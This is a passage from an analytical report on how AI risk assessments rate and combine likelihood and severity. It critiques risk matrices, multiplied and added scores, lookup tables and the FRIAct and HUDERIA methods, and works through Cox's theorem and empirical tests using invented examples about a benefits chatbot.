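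*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 members of the public, using the official vocabulary of the US intelligence agencies. It measured how far the range each person gave for a word overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no guidance and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the word. A table that opened on a click, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less. The paper also reports that in a later survey by Budescu's group, participants opened the table of meanings only one time in eight. An organisation that defines its levels in an appendix should therefore print the ranges on the form as well.

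Matrix axes also mislead people. Sutherland and colleagues gave members of the British public, matched to the population by age and sex, 18 questions comparing flood risks. In their first experiment, 1,426 people each saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a paragraph of text. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18, and only people who saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those who read the text.

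The second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the numbers on the axes. Half the participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the one before. The group with the 1 to 5 labels averaged 7.61, and the group with the 1 to 625 labels averaged 10.39. The second group still scored higher when the researchers excluded the questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which that group could answer by reading the labels off the axis.

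So people who knew that each level was five times the one below still reasoned poorly when the levels were labelled 1 to 5. The participants were not trained assessors, and too few had used matrices before to show whether practice helps. But executives and ministers who see a finished matrix are often not trained assessors either.

### Whether raters agree

Those experiments concern how people read ratings, and there is less evidence on how people assign them. Krisper reports, citing earlier research, that raters avoid the ends of a scale. He suggests adding a level more extreme than the assessors need, so that the most extreme level they do need is no longer at the end. He gives no figures for the size of the effect.

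The Delphi study gives some reason to doubt that AI experts always behave like this. Its panel rated how vulnerable different groups, such as users and developers, are to each risk on a scale of 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when 90% of the ratings fell within one level of the median. The panel reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% of those where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). A median of 5 means that at least half of the raters chose the top level, so they were willing to use it. A median of 5 also makes consensus more likely by construction, which partly explains the contrast. Still, the panel was often split when the median was 3, and a reader who saw only the median would not know this.

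People disagree about the severity even of harms that have already happened. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, often give the same incident different severity ratings because the reports are incomplete.

Some assessors now have a language model assign the rating. Models are repeatable, but a model can give the same wrong level every time, and a user can't assume that it errs on the side of caution. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four models rated how safely chatbots responded to users who might be suicidal. Agreement between five runs of the same model ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the four models was 0.78. But when researchers compared one of the models, GPT-4o, with clinicians, the most common disagreement was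 over responses that the clinicians rated as best practice and the model rated as having a high potential for harm. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity, five models instead rated risks lower than human professionals did.

### Harms that resist measurement

Severity levels defined by ranges of money work well for a lost benefit payment but poorly for discrimination, and Mantelero bases his case for ordinal levels on this difference. He argues that a sensor can measure a room's temperature exactly, but nobody can put a similarly exact number on how much a credit-scoring system discriminates against a group. People can still rate the effect from low to very high and compare the ratings before and after a change to the system's algorithm. He rates severity by how gravely the harm interferes with a right and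 how much effort it would take to reverse. He also keeps a separate rating for each right, because good data protection doesn't make up for discrimination.

This argument is persuasive about severity but much less so about likelihood. If the chatbot answers wrongly in 2% of English conversations and 8% of those in another language, the public body can measure and report both rates. It needs an ordinal judgment only for how bad it is to treat one group of claimants worse. Vei and colleagues defend ordinal severity on more practical grounds, arguing that exact scores for AI harms are often arbitrary and that ranks assume less.

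If the levels have to be verbal, written descriptions of each level, called anchors, make their meaning depend less on the reader. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes minor unfair discrimination as limited instances that affect a small number of people, major as tangible harm to several communities or groups, and severe as systemic harm across much of the population. With these anchors, an assessor can at least check how many people and groups a harm would reach.

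Other parts of the table are weaker. It describes the moderate level as "moderate levels of discrimination", which doesn't help raters recognise it. It has no clear place for a grave harm to very few people, such as one family that loses its home. It also uses public outrage as a sign of the severe level, so discrimination against an unpopular group might get a lower rating because fewer people would protest.

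Raters seem to agree more when anchors are precise. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had several models rate risks in medical answers written for patients, and measured their agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four categories that the models could recognise from explicit wording, such as a stated dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, which both required clinical judgment. Those two may be harder to rate, so better anchors might not close the whole gap.

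Anchors also cannot make levels equivalent across different kinds of harm, or evenly spaced within one kind. The Delphi study's severity scale had an anchor for every level, yet it put more than a million deaths at the same top level as "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues concede might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. The level below ran from about a hundred deaths to a million, a ten-thousandfold range, so two raters could apply its anchor correctly and agree on the level while thinking of very different disasters.

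## Combining likelihood and severity into one rating

The public body now has a pair of levels for each risk. Risk A, in which claimants get a wrong deadline, is level 5 for likelihood and level 2 for severity, written (5, 2). Risk B, in which the chatbot keeps applying old rules, is (2, 4). The body can fix only one this year, and its form requires a single rating for each risk to show which matters more. The assessors could multiply the two levels, add them, or look the pair up in a table.

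### Multiplying the levels

Teams that follow the UK government's guidance enter their scores for likelihood and impact in a workbook. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* defines the risk score as the product of the two, which runs from 1 to 25. A scores 5 × 2 = 10 and B scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the body would fix A first. But A's expected loss is £45,000 a year and B's is £500,000. The smaller risk gets the higher rating, which is called a rank reversal.

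The reversal happens because the two scales shrink the real differences by different amounts. A is nine times as likely as B (90% against 10%), but the levels turn this into a ratio of 5 to 2, or 2.5. B costs a hundred times as much as A when it happens (£5 million against £50,000), but the levels turn this into a ratio of 4 to 2, or 2. B has the larger expected loss in pounds because the hundredfold difference in severity outweighs the ninefold difference in likelihood, but A gets the higher rating because 2.5 is greater than 2.

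The body chose its own severity bands, so it might suspect that they are to blame. But the toolkit's bands don't put B first either:

| Toolkit scale for severity | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 5 × 2 = 10 or 5 × 3 = 15 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Cost to citizens, all together | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Cost to citizens, each | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

A has two possible scores in the first row because its loss of £50,000 falls on the boundary between two bands. At best, B ties with A.

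Multiplying two whole numbers from 1 to 5 can give only 14 different results, and most of them are low. A score of 12 is higher than the scores of 17 of the 25 possible pairs, even though it is less than half the maximum of 25.

Some ties are hard to defend. An almost certain but negligible harm (5, 1) and a rare but catastrophic one (1, 5) both score 5. On the body's scales, the first costs claimants less than £10,000 a year on average, while the cost of the second has no upper limit. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the chatbot tells carers who earn too much that they can keep claiming, and that 1,000 of them then have to repay £20,000 each. This risk, with a total loss of £20 million, is rated (1, 5). Its expected loss is £600,000 a year, more than B's, but its score of 5 is the lowest of the three. Multiplying the ratings therefore ranks the body's three risks in the reverse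 order of their expected losses.

Multiplying the two levels also ranks pairs of similar levels above uneven pairs with the same sum. The levels in (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1) all add up to 6, but their products are 9, 8 and 5. An organisation that ranks its risks this way will tend to put rare disasters below moderate harms that happen fairly often, without anyone having decided that it should.

The product is attractive mainly because it looks like the formula for expected loss. It is also quick to calculate, and raising either level always raises the score. It would track expected loss if the level numbers were roughly proportional to real probabilities and losses. A likelihood scale with equal bands comes close, because its upper limits of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% are proportional to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The severity levels would have to rise in the same way, say from £1 million to £5 million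 in equal steps. But then every loss under £1 million would be level 1, and the body would give A the same severity level as a harm that cost claimants £50.

The toolkit also lets teams weight a score by the relative importance of the risk. A team might care less about financial risk in an internal system and more about whether people can contest its outputs. Any weight above 1.25 on B would put it ahead of A. This could correct the reversal, but only if the team already knew that B was the larger risk, in which case it wouldn't need the score to rank them.

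Krisper describes failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method much older than AI risk assessment, which rates severity from 1 to 10 and multiplies it by other ratings to get a "risk priority number". The severity scale ranks four kinds of effect, rising from annoyances through failures of secondary functions and failures of primary functions to failures of safety. Multiplying by these ranks treats a danger to life as a fixed number of times worse than an annoyance.

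### Adding the levels

Adding gives A a score of 7 and both B and the carers' risk a score of 6, so the body would still fix A first. Sums can take only nine values, from 2 to 10, so they produce even more ties than products.

However, a sum is much easier to justify when both scales are logarithmic, because log (probability × loss) = log probability + log loss. If each level represents a value ten times the one below, adding levels is equivalent to multiplying the real quantities. Krisper describes an established use of this idea in ISO 26262, the car safety standard. Engineers rate severity, exposure and how well a driver could control the situation on roughly logarithmic scales. They add the ranks and convert the total into a safety level, which sets how demanding the development requirements are.

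The public body's severity scale already rises in tenfold steps, but its likelihood scale does not. Suppose it switches to tenfold likelihood bands, with 10% to 100% as level 5, 1% to 10% as level 4, and so on down. A stays at level 5, and its total is still 7. B, at exactly 10%, falls on the boundary between levels 4 and 5, so its total rises to 8 or 9. The carers' risk moves up to likelihood level 4, which brings its total to 9. Both of the larger risks now rank above A.

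The totals also acquire a rough meaning in pounds, provided neither level is open-ended:

| Total | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 7 | £1,000 to £100,000 |
| 8 | £10,000 to £1 million |
| 9 | £100,000 to £10 million |

Each range is wide because each level covers a tenfold range. If two totals differ by two or more, the risk with the higher total has the larger expected loss. If they differ by one, the order can be wrong, since a total of 7 might mean an expected loss of £90,000 and a total of 8 might mean £20,000.

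Multiplying the levels makes less sense on these scales. The pairs (3, 3) and (2, 4) both stand for an expected loss of £100 to £10,000, and both add up to 6, but their products are 9 and 8. An organisation that multiplies levels on logarithmic scales is multiplying logarithms, and the product doesn't correspond to anything about the risk.

So adding can work, but only because the body has fixed the ratio between successive levels as well as their order. It can do that for money and probabilities. But nobody has shown that each step on a scale from "slight negative impact" to "severe negative impact" multiplies the harm by the same factor, or by any factor.

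Outcome data can also justify adding scores together. Krisper mentions a 2018 scheme in which Austria's public employment service estimated people's chances of finding work by adding up weighted factors such as age, gender and education. The weights came from historical data instead of someone's preference. They also reproduced the bias in that data, giving women lower scores, and the scheme caused a public argument. An organisation assessing a new chatbot has no comparable record of outcomes, so it can't derive its weights this way.

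### The relabelling test

Products and sums both depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. The relabelling test examines this dependence by changing the numbers without changing the order of the levels, and checking whether the conclusion stays the same.

The test is easiest to follow with three levels. Compare a harm that is medium in both likelihood and severity with one that is high in likelihood and low in severity:

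| Numbers for low, medium, high | Medium × medium | High × low | Medium + medium | High + low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

With the usual scores of 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, multiplying likelihood by severity makes a medium–medium harm a larger risk than a high–low harm, 4 to 3. If high is scored 5 instead, the high–low harm is larger, 5 to 4. Adding the usual scores gives both harms a 4, but the high–low harm has the larger sum if high is 5, and the medium–medium harm does if high is 2.5.

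All three rows record the assessors' ratings equally well, so if two rows lead to opposite conclusions, the ratings alone can't determine which is right. More careful rating wouldn't help, because ten assessors could agree on every level and still get either result, depending on which row they used.

If a team defends its numbers by saying that everyone who uses the form understands the steps to be equal, it is claiming to know more than the order of the levels, and it needs evidence for that. To add the levels, it would also have to justify treating a step in likelihood as worth the same as a step in severity. No measurement could show that the two are worth the same, because that is a judgement about which risks matter more.

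For A and B, the body has to renumber each scale separately, because A's 5 is a likelihood and B's 4 is a severity, and a 90% chance is neither higher nor lower than a loss of £5 million. If it gives both scales the same new numbers, A always stays ahead, because both pairs contain a 2 and A's other level is 5 while B's is 4. If likelihood keeps the numbers 1 to 5 and severity becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, B scores higher, by 16 to 10 when the body multiplies and by 10 to 7 when it adds, so the ranking of A above B fails the test.

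Other rankings pass. A five-by-five grid has 25 pairs of levels, and so 300 ways to set one pair against another:

| How the two risks compare | Number of comparisons | Does the ranking survive renumbering? |
|---|---|---|
| One is higher on both scales | 100 | Yes |
| They share a level on one scale | 100 | Yes, but the shared band may hide a difference |
| One is higher in likelihood, the other in severity | 100 | No |

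When two risks share a level on one scale, any assignment of positive numbers to the levels ranks them in the same order, but their actual order may differ. If both are at likelihood level 1, the one with the lower severity can still be the larger risk, because level 1 covers such a wide range of likelihoods.

When one risk is likelier and the other is more severe, an assessor can always number the levels to make either risk rank higher. People most need a combination rule in these cases, because when one risk is both likelier and more severe, they can see that it is worse without arithmetic.

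If the levels run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, any risk at the bottom of one scale has a product of zero, whatever its level on the other. The carers' risk would drop from 5 to 0, the same score as a harm that is both rare and negligible. It would also fall below an unlikely and minor harm, whose score would drop only from 4 to 1. Adding the levels avoids this problem, because every total drops by two points and the order stays the same. Negative numbers distort products even more. If the levels run from −2 to 2, a harm at the bottom of both scales scores 4, the same as a harm at the top of both.

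Some AI assessments do use a zero. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework with ATLAS Aligned*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rate the feasibility of each known type of attack on an AI system from 0 to 3. They stress that feasibility is not a probability, so a 0 means only that the attack is in the lowest band given the system's security controls. The framework reports each attack's feasibility and impact as a pair. Multiplying the two ratings would make a devastating attack in the lowest feasibility band appear to carry no risk.

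### Looking the rating up in a table

In a lookup table, the designer has already chosen a rating for every pair of levels. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* gives Australian officials this one:

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
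| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Digital Transformation Agency used the same cells in its 2024 pilot. Officials still look up their ratings in a matrix under the current impact assessment tool, and the *Risk consequence guidance table* keeps the same five levels of consequence. The agency's current guidance refers officials to the tool's matrix without reprinting its cells, so they should take their ratings from the tool rather than from this older version.

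A likely, moderate harm (4, 3) is medium in this matrix, and an unlikely, severe one (2, 5) is high. Multiplying the usual numbers gives 12 for the first and 10 for the second, so no cut-off could make the second high and leave the first at medium. Adding gives 7 for both, so no cut-off could separate them.

The matrix gives more weight to severity than to likelihood. If both scales use the same numbers, adding or multiplying them always gives mirrored cells, such as (5, 2) and (2, 5), the same score. The matrix has ten pairs of mirrored cells. In two of them, the cell with the higher severity gets the higher rating, and in the other eight the ratings are equal.

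We can work out how much extra weight would produce this matrix. If likelihood is still numbered 1 to 5 but the consequences are numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, adding the two numbers reproduces all 25 cells, with totals below 5 rated low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 or more high. The likely and moderate harm now totals 7, and the unlikely and severe one totals 8. The step from moderate to major counts as much as two steps in likelihood, while every other step in consequence counts as much as one. The agency may never have thought of the matrix this way, but a table that involves no arithmetic can still be equivalent to adding a particular set of numbers, and someone has to be able to justify those numbers.

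Whether the matrix gives severity the right weight depends on what the levels mean. On the public body's scales, a likely and moderate harm might be a 65% chance of losing £500,000, an expected loss of £325,000. An unlikely and severe harm might be a 10% chance of losing £20 million, an expected loss of £2 million. The matrix correctly ranks the second harm higher. But if severity rose in equal steps, with a moderate loss of £3 million and a severe one of £5 million, the expected losses would be £1.95 million and £500,000, and the matrix's ranking would be wrong. The Australian levels are defined in words, so the right weight can't be calculated. The agency would have to argue that, for example, systemic discrimination deserves a high rating even when it is unlikely.

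The rating matters because, in the current tool as in the pilot, a use of AI can skip the full assessment only if all its ratings are low. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to have these assessments in place by 15 December 2026 for uses covered by its AI policy. Only six of the 25 cells in the older matrix are low, and none of them is in the major or severe row, so an official using that matrix could not avoid the full assessment by arguing that a major harm was rare. It would be hard to get the same result by multiplying likelihood and severity scores, because a rare, major harm scores 4, the same as an unlikely, minor one, which the matrix rates low.

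The best argument for a lookup table is that its designers can write a principle, such as never rating a major harm as low risk, directly into the cells, where critics can see it. If the likelihood and severity ratings are multiplied instead, critics have to work out what the multiplication implies before they can dispute it.

But the table has only three ratings for 25 pairs, so very different risks can get the same rating. If the public body used this matrix with its own levels, A, B and the carers' risk would all be medium, although their expected losses range from £45,000 to £600,000. Rating them the same avoids the reversal, but the body still wouldn't know which risk to fix first.

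A table can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example that uses the MIL-STD-882C matrix. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The one-ounce leak has negligible severity and is rated medium, while the ten-pound leak has marginal or critical severity and is rated high. But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The designers could not have fixed this by changing a cell, because 840 leaks a week and one leak a week both fall in the top frequency band.

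Fixed rules make ratings faster and more uniform. According to the iTnews article *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the New South Wales government has replaced lengthy self-assessments with a framework that "automatically" determines the right level of oversight, which could cut evaluation time from days to under half an hour. With fixed rules, the people who write the rules make the judgement instead of the assessor, so they need to defend it.

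### When severity is itself a combination

So far, the severity level has been a single judgement about money. Many harms differ in several ways at once, so assessors have to combine ratings into a severity level before they can use the matrix.

When a risk has several outcomes, the UK toolkit lets teams either weight the outcomes and calculate an overall impact score or use the highest score. Suppose B scores 5 for cost to citizens, 3 for public trust, 2 for media coverage and 2 for staff morale. With equal weights, the impact is 3 and the risk score is 2 × 3 = 6. If the team uses the highest score, the impact is 5 and the risk score is 2 × 5 = 10. Both methods follow the guidance, so two departments could give the same chatbot quite different scores. Averaging also lets a harmless outcome lower the score. If the team adds a fifth outcome that scores 1, the average falls to 2.6, although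 the claimants lose just as much money.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method treats severity as a combination of scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Reversibility is how far those people could be restored to their previous position.

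HUDERIA leaves the method of combining these parts, and of combining severity with probability, to the team or the authorities. They may choose a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. A concrete case shows how much this leaves open. Suppose wrong advice from the chatbot could cause one family to lose its home, or could leave thousands of claimants without a payment for a month. A team might rate the two harms like this, with 5 as the worst level in each column:

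| Harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversing it | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family loses its home | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Thousands miss a month's payment | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 45 |

The harms tie if the team adds the ratings, and the missed payments come first if it multiplies them. If the team ranks by scale and uses scope only to break ties, the lost home comes first. The Council of Europe suggests that a method take account of both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. This is a reminder not to overlook either, but it doesn't help much with choosing between them.

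The parts of severity can also overlap with likelihood. In HUDERIA, scope includes how exposed particular groups are. Its example, which is close to the chatbot, is that people on low incomes may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Mantelero puts exposure under likelihood, so a team that combined his likelihood scale with HUDERIA's severity scale would count exposure twice.

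### FRIAct's averages

Some methods do specify the calculation. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, propose a method called FRIAct for the fundamental rights assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. They work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Bocconi University and the Católica Global School of Law. Their method gives each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the system might affect its own score, built from ratings on scales of 1 to 10:

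severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) ÷ 2

probability of occurrence = (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2

impact significance = severity × probability of occurrence

Intensity is how bad the worst plausible outcome would be, and effort of remediation is how hard it would be to fix. Robustness is based on the system's measured performance, and a higher rating means worse performance. Assessors have no such measurements before deployment, so at that stage they use likelihood alone.

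The method therefore averages the scores within each factor and then multiplies the factors. Its worked example is an invented system that helps a bank decide on loans. In the scores published by MediaLaws, a media law publication, the potential harm to human dignity has an intensity of 10 and a remediation effort of 2, which average to a severity of 6. Multiplying this by a likelihood of 1 gives an impact significance of 6 out of a possible 100.

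Averaging intensity and remediation effort lets a low rating for one offset a high rating for the other, so the resulting severity doesn't show that one of them was extreme. A harm with an intensity of 10 and a low remediation effort can get a severity of 6. Its intensity is in the band that Cosentini and colleagues label "catastrophic", but a severity of 6 would be only "serious" on the same scale. A harm rated 6 for both factors would get the same severity. Taking the higher of the two ratings would give 10 for the first harm and 6 for the second.

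There is a reasonable argument for letting intensity and remediation offset each other, since a wrongly refused loan that the bank corrects the next day does less damage than one it can never correct. But a harm can be corrected only if somebody notices it. In the chatbot's risk B, paying 2,000 people what they are owed might take modest effort if the body knew who they were. Many of them never applied, because the chatbot told them not to, so the body may have no record of them. An assessor who considers only the payment might rate remediation at 2, while one who also considers finding the people might rate it at 9. With an intensity of 8, the severity would be 5 for the first assessor and 8.5 for the second.

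Cosentini and colleagues keep the scores for different rights separate, as Mantelero recommends, but the offsetting happens within each right, where it is harder to see.

It also happens on the probability side. After deployment, a system with 80% accuracy gets 8 out of 10 for performance, so its robustness score is 10 − 8 = 2. In the loan example, averaging this with the likelihood of 1 gives 1.5, which raises the impact significance for human dignity from 6 to 9. With 90% accuracy it would have stayed at 6, and with perfect accuracy it would have fallen to 3. Accuracy is a measurement but likelihood is a rank, and nothing shows that an error rate of 20% is equivalent to a likelihood rank of 2.

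Finally, FRIAct combines the impact significance score for each right, weighted at 70%, with a score from a questionnaire about the system's design and use, weighted at 30%. The questionnaire covers matters such as transparency and human oversight, and both scores are out of 100. A result below 50 passes, a result from 50 up to 75 requires mitigation or monitoring, and a result of 75 or more means the organisation can't develop the system as planned. Cosentini and colleagues call both the weights and the thresholds arbitrary.

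Before deployment, a harm in the "rare" band always passes unless an answer on the questionnaire halts the assessment outright, even if the harm is catastrophic and nearly impossible to put right. The paper doesn't mention this, but it follows from the arithmetic. A rare harm has a likelihood of at most 2, so even with the maximum severity of 10, its impact significance is at most 20, which contributes 14 points to the final score. The worst possible questionnaire result adds 30, for a total of 44, which still passes.

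## How often risk matrices rank risks wrongly

Multiplying the levels put the chatbot's three risks in the reverse order of their expected losses. How often such errors occur depends on where designers draw the matrix's cells and which risks people rate, so three invented risks can't show how common they are. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied both factors mathematically. He compared a risk's rating with its real size, which he took to be likelihood times severity, each on a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

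### Cox's three conditions

No matrix can match the product of likelihood and severity everywhere. A likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.2 give 0.18, and so do a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 0.6. All the risks of size 0.18 lie on a curve, which the straight edges of the cells can't follow. Cox therefore set three weaker conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains for non-mathematicians.

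Weak consistency requires every risk in the highest category to be larger than every risk in the lowest. A matrix that rated all high-severity harms as high risk would fail this requirement, because a harm with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.001 has a risk of 0.0007, which is smaller than many risks in the lowest category.

Betweenness requires that a small rise in both likelihood and severity never moves a risk straight from the lowest category to the highest. The hospital's matrix from the start of this report breaks this condition if each scale is split into equal thirds. A risk with a likelihood of 0.66 (medium) and a severity of 0.33 (low) is rated low. If the likelihood rises to 0.67 (high) and the severity to 0.34 (medium), the risk is rated high, although the product of likelihood and severity has risen only from 0.218 to 0.228.

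Consistent colouring requires equal risks to get the same rating. Since this is impossible throughout a matrix, Cox applies it only to the extremes. A cell must be low if it contains risks as small as those in the low cells and none as large as those in the high cells. It must be high if it contains risks as large as those in the high cells and none as small as those in the low cells. A cell can be medium if it lies between low and high cells or overlaps with both.

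Together, these conditions allow only one three-by-three matrix with three ratings:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low | Low | Low | Low |

When each axis is divided into equal thirds, every cell in the left column and bottom row includes risks close to zero, so none of them can be high. The centre cell can't be high either, because it touches the low cell in the bottom left corner.

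Suppose high likelihood with medium severity were rated high, as in the hospital's matrix. The smallest risk in that cell is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22. Risks in the cell for medium likelihood and low severity run from 0 to 0.22, so that cell has to be rated low. But the two cells meet at a corner, so these ratings break betweenness. The same argument rules out a high rating for medium likelihood with high severity.

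Therefore, only the top right cell can be high, and its risks start at 0.44. No risk in the left column or bottom row exceeds 0.33, so those five cells must be low. The other three cells are medium.

A four-by-four matrix also has only one permissible pattern, and Krisper reports two for a five-by-five matrix. In all of these patterns, a risk at the lowest level of either scale is rated low. Many organisations would deliberately reject this rule. The Australian matrix in the previous section, for example, never rates a major harm as low, however rare it is.

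Even a matrix that meets all three conditions can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.32 has a product of 0.30, and the matrix above rates it low. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.35 each has a product of only 0.12, but the matrix rates it medium. The conditions guarantee only that risks rated high are larger than risks rated low.

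### How many pairs a matrix can rank

Cox concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly drawn pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. A comparison is unambiguous if the ratings alone guarantee the order, which in a weakly consistent matrix happens when one risk is rated low and the other high. The matrix may still rank other pairs correctly, but without that guarantee.

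The fraction depends on how the risks are distributed. If likelihood and severity are independent and each is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common assumption, then 5/9 of risks in the matrix above are low and 1/9 are high. The share of pairs with one low risk and one high risk is then 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or 12%.

Many of the remaining pairs still come out in the right order. Under the same assumption, these are the results for all pairs:

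| Matrix | Same rating | Right order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that meets Cox's conditions | 43% | 56% | 1% |
| The hospital's | 33% | 63% | 4% |

Ties are therefore a much bigger problem than reversals for risks spread like this. Meeting Cox's conditions reduces reversals, but mainly by giving more pairs the same rating, and the matrix doesn't help anyone choose between two tied risks. The hospital's matrix ties fewer pairs, and it ranks more pairs correctly but also more pairs wrongly.

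### When a matrix does worse than a coin

The results are much worse if severe risks tend to be unlikely and likely risks tend to be mild. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for some risks of this kind. His example, restated in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015), uses a two-by-two matrix. The matrix rates a risk as high if likelihood and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

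Suppose that both scales are split at 0.5, and that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity:

| Severity | Likelihood | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

The risks rated low have products of likelihood and severity between 0.125 and 0.141, and those rated medium have products below 0.125, so every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. No risk is rated high, because likelihood and severity can't both exceed 0.5 if they add up to 0.75.

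If the severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, the matrix gives different ratings to 44% of pairs and ranks all of those pairs wrongly. Someone who followed the matrix and tossed a coin for the ties would choose the larger risk only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin every time.

The reversal happens because, in this example, the product of likelihood and severity is largest when the two are balanced. A risk is rated medium only if it exceeds 0.5 on one scale, which forces it below 0.25 on the other. The rating reflects the high value but gives too little weight to the low one.

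Negative correlation isn't enough to make a matrix rank risks wrongly, because the position of the split also matters. If likelihood and severity added up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, the balanced risks would be rated high and the lopsided ones medium. The matrix would then correctly rank every pair of risks that it rated differently. An assessor who has only the levels can't tell which case applies.

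### Whether AI risks follow this pattern

Vatanpour and colleagues expect a negative correlation between likelihood and severity in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards rarer. No study appears to have measured this correlation for AI risks. The chatbot's three risks do become less likely as severity increases, but they are invented.

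There is good reason to expect the same of a real list of AI risks. Organisations rarely launch a system that is likely to do grave harm, and rarely write down risks that are both unlikely and trivial. Suppose risks are spread evenly over the nine cells of a three-by-three grid, so that the correlation between their likelihood and severity levels is zero. Removing the risks with the highest likelihood and severity lowers the correlation to −0.23. Also removing those with the lowest likelihood and severity lowers it to −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

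But likelihood and severity can also rise together. If ten times as many claimants use the chatbot, an error is more likely to happen at least once in the year, and the total loss from it is larger. A team comparing two versions of the same system may therefore see a positive correlation, while a team comparing different hazards within one system sees a negative correlation.

### A test on infected blood

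Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's reversal in real data on infections transmitted by blood transfusion. They took the frequency of 12 infections from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996, using blood donor figures for all but one. They judged each infection's severity using criteria from Britain's National Health Service, and gave each severity level a value from 10 to 100,000, in tenfold steps. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's requirement.

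The matrix nevertheless put the real infections in the right order. Those it rated medium had larger products than those it rated low, and it rated none higher than medium. Products in the low category ranged widely, from 0.003 to 3.

The researchers had to add hypothetical infections to produce a reversal. They fitted a curve to the 12 infections and generated four more to fill a gap in the middle. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with products of only 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real infection, TT virus, as low, with a product of 3. The researchers concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

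This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from one matrix and 12 infections. The test also couldn't detect errors in the severity levels, because the researchers used the same levels to calculate the "true" risks. They calculated that Epstein–Barr virus, which was present in 90% of donors, was a risk 900 times as large as HIV, which was present in one in a million. This assumes HIV is 1,000 times as severe. If it were a million times as severe, HIV would be a slightly larger risk than Epstein–Barr.

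### A test on oil-industry matrices

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel checked matrices recommended in petroleum engineering papers. They searched a database of these papers, found 527 that mentioned risk matrices, and narrowed them down to 30, all published since 2000, that promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one.

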